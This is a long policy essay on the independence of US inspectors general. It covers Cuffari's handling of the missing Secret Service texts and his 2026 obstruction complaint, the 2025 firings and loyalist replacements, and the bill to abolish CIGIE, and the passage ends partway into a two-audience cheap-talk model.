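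In January 2026 Fox received an urgent-concern complaint about the agency's conduct. He asked several of the agency's offices, including its OIG, for their records. The OIG told one of his investigators that it was not aware of any "responsive documents", although it had begun a review of the same matter eight days earlier. On the fourteenth day Fox had to decide whether the complaint was urgent and credible, but he was not confident that his team had the evidence to decide.

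Atkinson had made his decision but could not get it to Congress, whereas Fox had sole authority to decide but could not get the facts in time. If the agencies can delay until the IG's 14 days run out, a director no longer needs to overrule the IG, and Congress receives a finding based on incomplete records. Another IG's office had contributed to the problem, so the obstruction did not come only from managers with something to hide.

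Fox had a reason to stress these difficulties, because he was asking Congress for criminal investigators with law enforcement powers, which he said 25 other IGs already had. His other examples support part of that request. In one, his investigators waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decline to prosecute an employee who had bought illegal firearm parts from a Chinese company, and the employee kept a security clearance throughout. Criminal investigators might have shortened that wait, but they would not necessarily have helped with the January complaint. Fox already had a legal right to the records he requested, though he told the committee that the law on access was "merely ornamental" without enforcement.

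## The Homeland Security inspector general and Congress, 2022 to 2026

Joseph Cuffari, a Trump appointee, became inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security in 2019. In July 2022 he told Congress that the Secret Service, the part of his department that protects the president, had lost text messages from around the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. His office had known of the loss for months, and Democrats in Congress accused him of keeping them waiting. In March 2026 he wrote to Congress again, this time accusing the department of obstructing his office.

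### When the office knew and when Congress found out

On 16 January 2021 the chairs of four House committees asked Homeland Security and other agencies for all their documents on the attack. Eleven days later the Secret Service began migrating its systems, which erased the messages. Cuffari's office asked for the service's electronic communications on 26 February. Two of the chairs, Carolyn Maloney and Bennie Thompson, set out this sequence in a letter of 26 July 2022 (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022).

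Accounts differ on when Cuffari's office learned of the loss. A source told CNN, in a story carried by television station KVIA, that the Secret Service had mentioned it as early as May 2021. The chairs' letter gave December 2021, based on briefings by Cuffari's office and the service. *Top Takeaways from DHS OIG Redacted Report on Secret Service January 6* (2024), a summary by Republican Rep. Loudermilk's office of a report from Cuffari's office, gives 23 February 2022. These dates may be compatible, since an informal warning can come long before formal confirmation. Even the latest is 20 weeks before Cuffari wrote to the House and Senate homeland security committees on 13 July.

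Cuffari's office had not pressed hard for the Secret Service's texts. In June 2021 he asked for a month of messages from 24 of its employees, and CNN reported that the service could supply only one exchange. On 27 July his deputy Thomas Kait told the department by email that the office no longer wanted the service's phone records and texts. The office asked again for certain texts on 3 December. Kait later edited a February 2022 memo to the department, cutting a passage that stressed the importance of the texts and criticised the department for not providing them. House Oversight Committee Democrats published this evidence in *Chairs Maloney and Thompson Release New Evidence on DHS IG's Handling* (2022).

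Cuffari sent Congress two half-yearly reports during this time. In November 2021 he wrote that the department had "significantly delayed" access to its records. He did not name the Secret Service, and he said records had begun to arrive after the secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, reminded staff to cooperate. In June 2022 he named the service but mentioned only a delay. According to HuffPost, his staff and lawyers had approved five paragraphs on the problem, including the missing texts, but Cuffari left the paragraphs out of the report. POGO found that he had also considered a six-page public alert about the records and decided against it.

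Maloney and Thompson asked Cuffari to step aside from the inquiry into the erased texts and asked CIGIE to appoint another IG. They argued that the IG Act required him to report such a serious problem immediately and that he had never sent a seven-day letter. Few IGs send one, since they prefer to press the agency in private, but that was no longer a reason to wait once Cuffari's office knew the texts were gone. The chairs thought investigators might have lost evidence because of the delay, and noted that Horowitz's office had once recovered thousands of missing FBI texts.

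They also cited older complaints. According to press reports, Cuffari had rejected his career staff's proposals to investigate the Secret Service's use of force and its Covid precautions, and had tried to censor findings about domestic abuse and sexual harassment by department employees.

Late notice helps the agency even if the IG does not intend it to. The Secret Service already knew what had happened to its texts, so Cuffari's silence kept only Congress uninformed. IGs have no fixed rule on how long to wait before telling Congress, so a committee can hardly tell whether a delay is tact or a favour. If Cuffari's delay was a favour, it could have had more than one beneficiary, because the Secret Service answered to Mayorkas, a Biden appointee, and the missing messages included those of agents who had guarded Trump.

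### Cuffari's answer and the reviews of his conduct

Cuffari called the criticism "meritless" in an email to his staff, without specifying which criticism he meant, according to AlterNet, which cited Politico. The committees had asked for documents and interviews with two of his deputies. By mid-August he had refused their requests, and the chairs threatened "alternate measures" in a letter that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) quoted.

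Earlier in August the chairs had released a 2013 memo about Cuffari's time in the Justice Department's OIG. Colleagues there had accused him of misleading investigators and recommended a deeper review, but he retired shortly afterwards (Axios, *DHS inspector general previously accused of misleading investigators*, 2022). In June 2023 he told a House hearing that he routinely deleted the texts on his government phone because he did not consider them federal records (POGO, *DHS Watchdog Regularly Purges Texts on Gov't Phone Despite Ongoing Investigation*).

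The fullest review came from CIGIE's Integrity Committee, which sent President Biden its findings on 2 October 2024. Nextgov's *DHS IG committed 'substantial misconduct,' governmental watchdog finds* (2024) summarises them. The committee found that Cuffari had given the Senate misleading answers before his confirmation by not disclosing that he was under investigation when he retired in 2013. He had also spent $1.4 million on a law firm to investigate three former senior members of his staff, most likely in retaliation for their complaints about him. The committee recommended "appropriate action, up to and including removal". It also found that one of the three, Jennifer Costello, had wrongfully resisted his leadership and told staff that he was "dumber than a box of rocks". She had by then received nearly $1.2 million to settle her retaliation claim.

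The committee did not investigate whether Cuffari had told Congress about the texts too late. It said that it was unlikely to learn more, that it expected key witnesses to resist, and that it did not want to delay its other findings. The accusation therefore rests on the chairs' documents and on press reports. The documents are strong evidence that the office held back information, but they do not show why.

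Cuffari had tried to stop the investigation by suing the Integrity Committee, but a federal court dismissed the case in 2023. In February 2024, two years before he complained to Congress about the department, he asked the Republican chairs of two House committees to intervene against an inquiry by the Democratic minority. He argued that a minority's inquiry was not an investigation by the committee. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2024) replied in a letter that he was using the majority's position as a "shield".

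Several Republicans took Cuffari's side. Rep. Hageman's office (2024) published a letter asking why the Integrity Committee had not questioned the employees the law firm had criticised. The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* reports the allegation that the committee singled out Cuffari, a Trump appointee, after he criticised Biden's border policies.

House Republicans also asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to examine the committee. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) covered five investigations. None met the legal limit of 150 days, and the longest took 1,246. In four, the committee's final report differed from the conclusions of the OIG that had investigated. These are serious faults, but in two of the four the committee had rejected an allegation that the investigators thought proven, which does not suggest that it was eager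 to find against IGs. GAO did not name the five cases, so its findings do not settle whether the committee treated Cuffari fairly.

Biden had taken no action by December 2024, Government Executive reported. A month later Trump returned to office and fired most of the cabinet departments' IGs. He kept Cuffari, although he could have cited the Integrity Committee's recommendation as grounds for removing him. Democrats, who had called Cuffari unfit for years, could see the decision as a reward for his slow handling of January 6, while Republicans, who had argued that the process was unfair, could see it as a correction.

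### The letter of March 2026

On 2 March 2026 Cuffari wrote to the chairs and senior Democrats of three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, later released the letter. It includes a list of 11 refusals. Nearly all of them involve databases, and they include these:

- In November 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) cut off an enforcement database that Cuffari's auditors had used for about ten years.
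- In September 2025 the department ended his investigators' standing access to records of employees and contractors cleared to see secrets. They now had to ask case by case, which could reveal whom they were investigating.
- The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, supplied extracts from a passenger database but no direct access, so auditors could not check the extracts.
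- The department's intelligence office refused to take the last formal step that would let OIG staff see a classified programme. They needed it to review how the Secret Service had handled threat intelligence before the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life, and the agency that owned the data had agreed.

Cuffari considered the worst case to be a pending criminal investigation that another law enforcement agency had asked his office to join in early 2025. The department offered access to a counterintelligence database, but on conditions that would have revealed details of the investigation to people who might be connected to it.

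Cuffari had written to the secretary, Kristi Noem, in December. According to Cuffari, her general counsel, James Percival, answered in January that the inspector general's office must first justify its requests under "six distinct variables". Cuffari found no basis for them in the IG Act. Percival also warned against "fishing expeditions". The department told reporters that Cuffari had not supplied the information it needed, that he had acted in bad faith by going to Congress, and that his office was entirely responsible (La Raza's *El DHS bloqueó investigaciones por abusos de ICE* (2026)).

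The department's complaint has some merit where the OIG wanted live data to look for future audit subjects, as it did with one immigration portal. An agency might reasonably want to know what the auditors were looking for. But the complaint is weak for the criminal case and the review of the attempt on Trump's life, which both had definite purposes.

The Homeland Security secretary has a statutory power to stop an IG's inquiry or limit the records available to it on national security grounds. The secretary must give the IG written reasons, and the IG must then tell Congress. Government Executive's *DHS implies it will stop certain oversight investigations, senator alleges* (2026) reported that Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, had accused the department in February of threatening to use this power. Cuffari wrote that Noem had since asked him for a list of all pending matters, including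 criminal investigations, so that she could consider ending some. But neither she nor any earlier secretary had sent him the written notice. Like Maguire in 2019, the department was restricting the IG without using the power that would have required it to explain itself to Congress.

### The hearing and its aftermath

Noem testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee the next day. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, asked whether anybody knew "how bad it has to be" for an inspector general to complain in public. He promised to hold up Senate business until the department answered his questions, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026). Grassley raised a classified report on undercover tests of airport checkpoints. Cuffari's office had run the tests after the department let travellers keep their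 shoes on. Grassley had heard that a department memo barred Cuffari from discussing the report with certain committees. He also said GAO had been unable to obtain it, according to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*.

Peters opened an inquiry the day after the hearing. In a letter to Percival, he quoted Percival's earlier warning to Cuffari that telling Congress about the access problems could be "bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation". Greenblatt, who had chaired CIGIE until 2025, called Cuffari's letter an "extraordinary step" in the 5 March *Statement on Allegations DHS Obstructed Inspector General Raise Serious Concerns*. Trump dismissed Noem the same week, though she also faced other complaints.

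Democrats soon began sending Cuffari requests. On 18 March Thompson, who had urged Biden to remove him in 2024, joined two other senior House Democrats in asking him to look into Noem associate Corey Lewandowski's influence over the department (House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026)). A week later Welch and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, asked him how the obstruction was affecting any inquiry into Noem's approval of advertising contracts without competitive bids. In September Senate Democrats asked for an investigation into whether the department had unlawfully accessed state voting records, according to Knutson (2026) in *Senate Dems demand watchdog probe into new DHS whistleblower allegations*.

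The restrictions did not stop his office from criticising the department. In August it reported that ICE had spent millions on inadequate technology for its investigators while shifting staff from drug cases to immigration (Wilkinson, 2026, *'Atrocious' tech hurt ICE investigation branch efforts to counter fentanyl influx*). In September it found that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns, a finding the department disputed (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*).

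Neither the department nor Cuffari appears to have announced an agreement on the databases. On 4 November Thompson wrote to Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, about the department's "repeated refusal to cooperate" with requests from Thompson's own committee, and demanded answers by 2 December (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026)).

### Why an IG accused of shielding the department turned against it

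Cuffari's 2026 letter was franker than his half-yearly reports, since it named the offices that had refused him and gave dates. The criticism of 2022 may have taught him to tell Congress sooner, but if so, not much sooner. He first asked for the counterintelligence database on 3 April 2025 and told the committees about it eleven months later. In between, he obtained a promise of access, which the department did not keep, and appealed to Noem. As in 2021, he tried to settle the matter inside the department first.

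The department's behaviour changed much more. In 2021 Mayorkas told staff to cooperate, and the OIG began to receive records. In 2025 the department withdrew access that the OIG had held for years, and the department's general counsel disputed the OIG's right to the records. One request on Cuffari's list, for border data, dates from ten days before Trump took office, so some of the trouble may predate his administration. The list is Cuffari's own account, and the department rejects it, but GAO's failure to get the airport report and complaints from two Republican senators make it more credible.

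A third possibility is that Cuffari reports to Congress when it suits his party. That could explain his conduct in 2022, when early notice would have helped Democrats investigating Trump's supporters. It does not explain 2026, when he embarrassed a Trump secretary and gave Democrats material for their own inquiries. However, he also sent the letter to Republicans, who were likely to be interested in his complaint about the review of the attempt on Trump's life.

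The evidence best supports the explanation that the department changed. Cuffari may also have been acting partly to protect his own office both times, though no document proves it. In 2022 a full account of the missing texts would have exposed his deputy's email dropping the request for them. In 2026 the department was taking away powers his office needed, and a full account mostly exposed the department.

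Party advantage better explains how members of Congress treated Cuffari. The Integrity Committee's findings had not changed between Thompson's call for his removal and Thompson's request for an investigation, but the administration had, and Cuffari was now in a position to investigate it.

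## Inspectors general who back the administration, 2025 and 2026

Cuffari kept his job on 24 January 2025, when President Trump fired 17 other IGs. The White House personnel office sent each of them a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and the agency heads then cut off their access to buildings and computers. In February Trump fired Paul Martin, the IG of the US Agency for International Development, a day after Martin's office warned about the effects of dismantling the agency. Several of the replacements had worked for Trump or for the officials they now audit, and some argue that an IG should help the administration reach its goals.

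### The fired inspectors general in court

Eight of the fired IGs sued in February 2025, arguing that Trump had broken the IG Act by giving Congress neither 30 days' notice nor specific reasons for each removal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Storch v. Hegseth*. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost certainly violated the Act, but she refused to reinstate the IGs. She reasoned that losing a month in office did them no irreparable harm, because Trump could give notice and lawfully remove them again 30 days later.

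Reyes left open whether the government owes the fired IGs back pay while she waited for the Supreme Court to decide Trump v. Slaughter, a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. The court has since held that the president must have the constitutional power to remove his "subordinates". Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, explain that the ruling left it unclear which lower-ranking officials Congress may still protect. The first district judge to face that question upheld the protections. The fired IGs are asking for less than those protections, since the IG Act lets a president remove an IG for any reason as long as he notifies Congress first. The Clearinghouse still listed their case as ongoing in July 2026.

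### Who replaced them

By spring 2026 the Senate had confirmed eight new IGs, including those at Defense, Veterans Affairs, Labor, and Health and Human Services. According to *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, most of them have ties to the administration, although the law requires presidents to choose IGs without regard to party.

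Platte Moring, the new Defense IG, was a political appointee in Trump's first term. His staff proposed evaluating how the military chose targets in its strikes on boats suspected of smuggling cocaine. Moring froze the proposal because he wanted to consult the department's leaders and feared that the review "could become highly political". In a letter to the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), he declined to investigate another matter that the secretary had "decided not to pursue". An IG who accepts that as a reason lets the agency head control what the office investigates.

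According to CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), 29 of the 72 federal IG posts had no permanent IG at the end of 2025, and the number was the same in July 2026. Under a 2022 law, the departed IG's deputy takes over, and the president can replace the deputy only with a senior official who already works in an IG's office. Career officials therefore run most of the offices whose IGs need Senate confirmation. Executive Functions considers this better than having the Senate confirm dozens more loyal IGs.

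### Cheryl Mason at Veterans Affairs

Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, before Trump chose her as inspector general of Collins's department. In 2026 she also became chair of CIGIE, the joint council of inspectors general.

*From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an August 2026 investigation by the news site NOTUS, describes how Mason changed the office's dealings with Congress. Under her predecessor, the veterans committees got a week's notice of reports and an offer of a briefing on any that were not routine. Mason briefs them only on the day of release, and only if members ask. Two people told NOTUS that she had told staff that Collins requested the change.

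She also stopped issuing public alerts about urgent problems after Collins's office complained that they distracted senior staff. She removed one report's passages on how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the department. Mason told her staff that the subject was outside the report's scope, but they had heard about it from medical staff during the review and thought it belonged in the report.

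Much of this comes from unnamed employees who may resent a new boss, but Mason confirmed the changes to the alerts and briefings. She said she passes Collins's concerns to her staff and makes the final decisions herself. Even if she does, Collins's department can see a draft and prepare its reply while the committees wait for publication. Mason's notice rule applies to every report, but this does little to protect her from a charge of favouritism, because the side that benefits seems to have asked for the rule.

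### Anthony D'Esposito at Labor

Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman from New York, became the Labor Department's IG in December 2025. He praises Trump on social media and reposts the White House's messages. On 14 August 2026 he spoke alongside Trump at a campaign event in New York and told voters they had "no choice anymore but to vote Republican".

D'Esposito has also acted jointly with the department he oversees. According to a Daily Beast article by Greenblatt, the former CIGIE chair, D'Esposito and the acting secretary of labor directed financial institutions to freeze nearly $1 billion in unspent money tied to fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits. D'Esposito said in an interview that he would not hide his conservative views or his support for the administration's priorities.

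Greenblatt accepted the aim of fighting fraud but objected that an official who helps carry out a policy cannot later judge impartially whether it was lawful or worked. For this reason, the IG Act forbids agencies to transfer "program operating responsibilities" to their IGs. If the banks froze some honest claimants' money, the claimants could complain to the department's OIG, but the head of that office had signed the directive.

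Greenblatt made a similar complaint about T. March Bell, the IG at Health and Human Services. Bell wrote to each state's Medicaid fraud unit and threatened to cut off its federal money. He criticised the department's earlier leaders and announced that "under President Trump and Vice President Vance's leadership, that ends today".

Greenblatt's practical objection is stronger than his legal one. He wrote that the two IGs' actions "appear inconsistent" with the Act, and he accused Bell outright of violating it. But IGs ordinarily look for stolen benefits, and signing one directive falls short of running a programme.

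### The report on Lori Chavez-DeRemer

On 3 September 2026 D'Esposito's office published a damaging report on Lori Chavez-DeRemer, who had been Trump's labor secretary until April. NPR's *4 things investigators learned about the dysfunction at Trump's Labor Department* summarises it. An anonymous complaint had prompted the inquiry, and after interviewing 53 current and former employees the investigators found merit in every allegation:

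- Her chief of staff and his deputy bullied employees. She seemed to know about it and did not stop them.
- She sent subordinates to her home during working hours to hang up her laundry and organise her wardrobe.
- Her staff added official events to personal trips so that the government would pay. She took over her deputy's speaking engagement in Las Vegas after a lobbyist gave her rodeo tickets, which she did not report.
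- She had an "inappropriately close and unprofessional relationship" with a member of her security detail. The investigators checked hotel door-lock records but could not prove a romance.

They concluded that she had broken department policies and ethical standards, but not that she had committed a crime. Her lawyer stressed that they had found no violation of law.

By then Chavez-DeRemer had been gone for more than four months, so publication did the administration little harm. She had resigned the day before investigators were due to interview her. As Horowitz had told the Senate, an IG cannot compel a former official to testify, so resigning let her avoid their questions, and the findings lack her account. Publishing after a secretary had left also set little precedent, since the State Department's OIG had reported on Pompeo's use of staff for errands three months after he left office.

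The investigation is better evidence of independence than the report, because it began while the secretary was in office. Her chief of staff, his deputy and the security officer had all left by the time she resigned. An IG loyal first to her would probably not have let the investigation go that far.

However, NOTUS reported that D'Esposito fired his office's head of investigations almost as soon as he arrived, and that this official had been leading the inquiry into the alleged relationship. His office did not comment. The inquiry continued and found against her, so if he meant to stop it, he failed or changed his mind. But nobody outside the office can tell whether the original investigator would have found more.

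D'Esposito could also have investigated the secretary without opposing the president. The findings concern how she treated her staff and spent public money, not administration policy, and a president can be glad to lose a secretary who embarrasses him. Executive Functions similarly suggests that Cuffari's complaint against Noem may have suited a White House that already wanted her out. But the essay, written before Chavez-DeRemer resigned, could not explain why the White House would let D'Esposito investigate her while Trump still seemed to favour her.

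The report is therefore reasonable evidence that the agency head had not captured D'Esposito. It does not show how he would treat a programme the president cares about, such as the benefits freeze he signed himself. Greenblatt, who had criticised D'Esposito severely, gave him limited credit in the *Mark Greenblatt Statement Regarding DOL IG Report on Lori Chavez-DeRemer* because he "did not terminate this investigation" and allowed publication. Greenblatt gave much of the remaining credit to the investigators.

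Steven Stebbins, a career official who was acting IG at the Defense Department before Moring, completed a very critical report on sitting Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the Signal messaging app. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had jointly requested the inquiry. Executive Functions argues that this made it harder for Hegseth to stop the inquiry.

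### Fewer audits and fewer auditors

Cabinet department OIGs have produced less since the firings. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan research group whose figures NOTUS cites, found that they issued 15 percent fewer audits on average in the first half of fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to March 2026) than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, and about a quarter fewer investigative reports. Their staffing was down by nearly 20 percent.

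The loss of staff could account for the whole fall in audits, since staffing fell by 20 percent and audits fell by less. Investigative reports fell slightly more than staffing did. A government shutdown also took up about six weeks of that half-year. FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office* describes how such lapses in funding affected Cuffari's office, which had not posted either of its last two half-yearly reports.

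Some agencies also refused to cooperate. René Rocque, the Education Department's acting IG, met the secretary in May 2025 about "unreasonable denials and delays" in a review of the department's staff cuts. The administration replaced Rocque shortly afterwards. The IG office's final report on the cuts includes a section on what its auditors could not examine.

The number of audits would be a poor way to detect a change of loyalty, so none of this rules one out. The report from which Mason removed passages still counts as one report, and an inquiry that Moring never opens may leave auditors free to finish something else. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) point out in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* that people have mostly judged IGs by arrests, indictments and money recovered. An office could do well on those measures by pursuing benefit fraud without investigating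 its agency's leaders.

Staff cuts can also influence loyalty. Executive Functions accuses the administration of using the threat of further cuts to gain leverage over IGs. For fiscal 2027 the White House proposed to remove 85 full-time posts from Cuffari's office, and acknowledged in its budget papers that this would limit the audits the office could do for Congress. The Justice Department's OIG declined to investigate whether the FBI had fired people for political reasons, partly because of "limited resources". Either a shortage of staff or fear of doing the work could explain such a decision. Comparing offices that lost similar shares of their staff under different kinds of IG would help to separate the two explanations, but the Partnership's averages combine those offices.

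### The argument for sharing the president's priorities

The IGs who favour closer relations with the administration are not all loyal to the same person. Brian Harrison, the acting IG at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, told a joint meeting of the department's staff and his own that Congress had meant IGs to be "the strong right arm of the secretary". He thinks independence should reduce friction between them. Harrison is a career official, so acting IGs with career backgrounds do not always keep their distance from the agency. Bell has said he investigates "to support the initiatives of President Trump" and those of the agency head. Mason told NOTUS that she works for the president and is part of her department.

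Their position rests on the Justice Department's 1977 constitutional argument that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power. The ruling in Slaughter has strengthened that argument. Trump still sends Congress his reasons for choosing acting IGs, but in his letters he denies that Congress "can limit my power to remove any officer".

The White House budget office disputes that inspectors general were neutral before. Without offering evidence, it called them "corrupt, partisan" and said that some "have lied to the public". If that were true, an inspector general who declared his politics would at least be more honest than one who hid them.

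Part of the argument is sound. No OIG can audit everything, and it is as legitimate for an IG to choose subjects based on the president's interest in benefit fraud as on a committee chairman's interest in the IRS. Funk, who had little patience with captured IGs, thought that an IG should support the president's budget. But an IG who agrees with the president that fraud is a serious problem can still report that a campaign against it froze the wrong accounts. The president's power to dismiss an IG also does not determine what the IG should report while in office.

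Harrison's account of what Congress wanted is weaker, because an IG who served only the secretary would resemble the Agriculture Department's IG of 1962, and Congress chose not to copy that arrangement.

Former IGs reply that an IG who takes sides loses the trust that makes the work useful. "You've co-opted the umpire and made them part of your team," Greenblatt told NOTUS. In The Daily Beast he argued that whistleblowers, agency employees and Congress must believe that an IG will follow the facts. Larry Turner, whom D'Esposito replaced, worried that an IG's politics make staff "reluctant to write certain things". In *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (2026), Jay Lerner, another former IG, describes IGs as caught between the executive branch's priorities and their statutory independence. He thinks the debate over reforming them is reaching a critical point.

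In Public Domain's *Profiles of the Purge*, Greenblatt also made a prediction that should concern Republicans: if Trump installs loyal IGs, the next Democratic president will fire them and install others. Each party would then face the other's IGs whenever it lost the presidency. Greenblatt lost his job in the January 2025 firings, so he is not impartial. But Trump had appointed him in 2019, he reported on misconduct under both parties, and he praised D'Esposito when he thought D'Esposito deserved it.

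Eichenthal and his co-authors propose strengthening IGs with fixed terms, protected budgets and a rule that presidents may remove an IG only for cause. After Slaughter the courts might strike down the removal rule, but protecting an OIG's budget would not restrict the president's choice of IG.

### Congress and the bill to abolish CIGIE

Grassley and Dick Durbin, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Trump for the missing notice and reasons soon after the firings. Reyes noted in her ruling that he had not answered, according to CBS News. Another 29 Democratic senators filed a brief supporting the fired IGs, according to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*. In June 2025, six House Democrats introduced the *Integrity in Government Act of 2025*, which would limit the grounds for removing certain IGs.

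The Senate confirmed the replacements, voting on Moring in a batch with other nominees. Executive Functions blames Congress for much of the IGs' loss of independence. It argues that the 2022 law has largely worked, because Trump has mostly followed its rules on acting IGs, but that the law's drafters also relied on the Senate to reject nominees who were not independent.

Congress did help CIGIE when the White House budget office withheld its money. CIGIE had more than $27 million in its account but could not legally spend it without the office's approval, so it closed on 1 October 2025. According to CREW, it stopped providing training, halted its investigations of IGs and shut down more than two dozen websites and hotlines that it ran for other OIGs. The budget office released some of the money 48 days later, after pressure from Grassley and Senator Susan Collins, also a Republican. It has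 since released the money in quarterly instalments.

In July 2026 Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9725, which would abolish CIGIE. The White House budget director would take over some of its functions, including writing policies for training OIG staff, planning joint work across government and mediating disputes between OIGs. The bill would also eliminate CIGIE's Integrity Committee.

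The bill's supporters rely on a GAO report criticising the Integrity Committee's slow investigations and poor record-keeping, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*. In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report*, senior Republicans described five years of concern about the Integrity Committee. But GAO recommended repairs rather than abolition, and Mason agreed to make them. She told GAO that IGs who fall short must be held accountable in some way. An early draft, *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2025*, was printed on 8 May 2025, months before GAO reported, so the plan to abolish CIGIE did not begin with GAO's findings.

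Opponents object most to the role of the budget director, who works directly for the president. CREW and its allies argue that this official should not write the policies for auditing agencies that the president controls. The bill would also leave people without the committee that now receives complaints about IGs. In the six months to March 2026 the committee received 1,508 complaints and referred 41 for review. Some complaints are surely partisan, as Republicans suspected of the one against Cuffari, but anyone who thought D'Esposito or Mason too close to the administration would also be unable to complain to the committee.

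The House oversight committee approved the bill to abolish CIGIE before the August recess, according to POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt to Defang Watchdogs*. American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026), published on 24 September, lists that vote as the bill's latest step. Former IGs urged Congress to reject the bill in a letter POGO (2026) published. Newhouse reported that in September a panel of former CIGIE leaders proposed ways to reform the council instead.

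## What the cases share, and a model of reporting to two audiences

D'Esposito's critics accuse him of siding with the president who appointed him, while George's critics accused him of siding with the sitting president's opponents. People in both parties have accused IGs of taking sides, though those IGs did very different things. The table compares five disputes.

| Dispute | Who asked for the work | Who heard first | Who said the IG took sides | What followed |
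|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party audit, 2013 | Members of Congress, mostly Republicans | The IRS, which answered a draft two weeks before publication | Democrats in Congress | George stayed, and his office audited other criteria in 2017 |
| FBI reports, 2018 and 2019 | Leaders of several committees, outside groups and the public (2018 report) | Justice Department officials and the special counsel | Trump, before either report came out | Horowitz kept the post until he moved to another in 2025 |
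| Ukraine complaint, 2019 | An intelligence employee | The acting director of national intelligence | Republicans in Congress, then Trump | Trump removed Atkinson, and Congress later strengthened the IG's authority |
| Homeland Security, 2022 and 2026 | Cuffari's own office, which wanted the records | The department | Democrats in 2022, the department in 2026 | Cuffari stayed, with no announced agreement on the databases |
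| Labor and Veterans Affairs, 2025–26 | An anonymous complainant (Labor) | The department (Veterans Affairs) | Former IGs and some employees | The labor secretary left before the report on her came out |

The agency's side heard before Congress did in each case, so the order of notice does not distinguish a captured IG from a careful one. The length of the delay is more useful. It was two weeks for the whistleblower's complaint and at least 20 weeks for the missing Secret Service texts.

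George and Cuffari kept their jobs after members of Congress demanded action against them, but Atkinson lost his after the president turned against him. Garvey (2021), in *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, counts two permanent and two acting IGs whom Trump removed or replaced over two months in 2020. These cases give IGs a reason to fear the president more than Congress, although Trump kept Horowitz after making accusations against him.

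The cases don't show how often such disputes arise. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) counts 2,042 audit, inspection and evaluation reports from federal IGs in fiscal 2024, and presumably few of them led anyone to question an IG's loyalty.

Members of the minority party have reason to ask an IG for help because they lack a committee chair's powers. WRAL's *Inspectors general are in demand during the Trump era* quotes John Conyers, then the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, as saying that he and his colleagues had sent the administration more than 40 letters without getting a substantive answer. But Issa had his own subpoena power as a committee chairman when he approached George's office.

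Staffing is one explanation. Kinnard (2026), in the draft dissertation *Three Essays on Congressional Governance in the 21st Century*, puts total OIG staff at about 14,000 in 2024, compared with 2,372 congressional committee staff in 2022. A contributor to the Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* uses statistical models to argue that Congress largely reduced its own oversight work by creating IGs. Kinnard adds that an IG's finding, unlike a committee's own report, is credible to both parties, which makes it more useful against an opponent.

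### Scope, timing, conclusions and the person

The charge of taking sides covers at least four complaints, and each needs different evidence.

A complaint about scope, such as the Democrats' against George, is that the IG asked the wrong question. To settle it, somebody has to collect the evidence that the auditors left out, because checking the report for errors is not enough.

Timing is easier to check because letters and emails have dates, but dates do not show motives, as Cuffari's delay over the missing texts shows.

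Barr's dispute with Horowitz was over a conclusion, which is the healthiest of the four kinds of dispute because people can argue from the published evidence without questioning the IG's motives.

Complaints about an inspector general personally are the hardest to answer. No document could have refuted Trump's statement that he had lost confidence in Atkinson, whereas D'Esposito's campaign speech was public, so anyone could judge it.

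Complaints about an inspector general sometimes rest on complaints about particular reports. *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness* (Hudak and Wallack, 2016) gives the example of Charles Edwards, who was acting inspector general at Homeland Security while he sought the permanent post. Whistleblowers said he ordered them to remove damaging material about the Secret Service from a report. In April 2014 a Senate subcommittee concluded that he had edited or delayed reports to accommodate department officials, had taken legal advice from the department's lawyers instead of his own, and had "jeopardized the independence" of the office.

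People often move from criticizing a report to criticizing the inspector general, as Democrats did with George. A badly chosen scope is evidence of bias only if the IG would have chosen a better one had the parties been reversed, which is rarely knowable. The distinction also affects the remedy, because replacing an IG does little about narrow requests if the next one receives the same letters from the same committee.

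### A speaker with two listeners

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) analyse a problem much like an IG's. Someone who knows the truth talks to two listeners who do not, and both then act on what they believe. Farrell and Gibbons ask whether the speaker will be honest, and whether it matters if the listeners hear the claim together or separately. "Cheap talk" means claims that take no money or effort to make, commit nobody to anything and cannot be verified.

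In the model the world is in one of two states, and only the speaker knows which. Each listener chooses between two actions, one right for state 1 and the other right for state 2. The speaker also cares what the listeners do:

- If the first listener acts correctly, the speaker gains v1 in state 1 or v2 in state 2.
- If the second listener acts correctly, the speaker gains w1 in state 1 or w2 in state 2.
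- A listener who takes the wrong action gives the speaker nothing.

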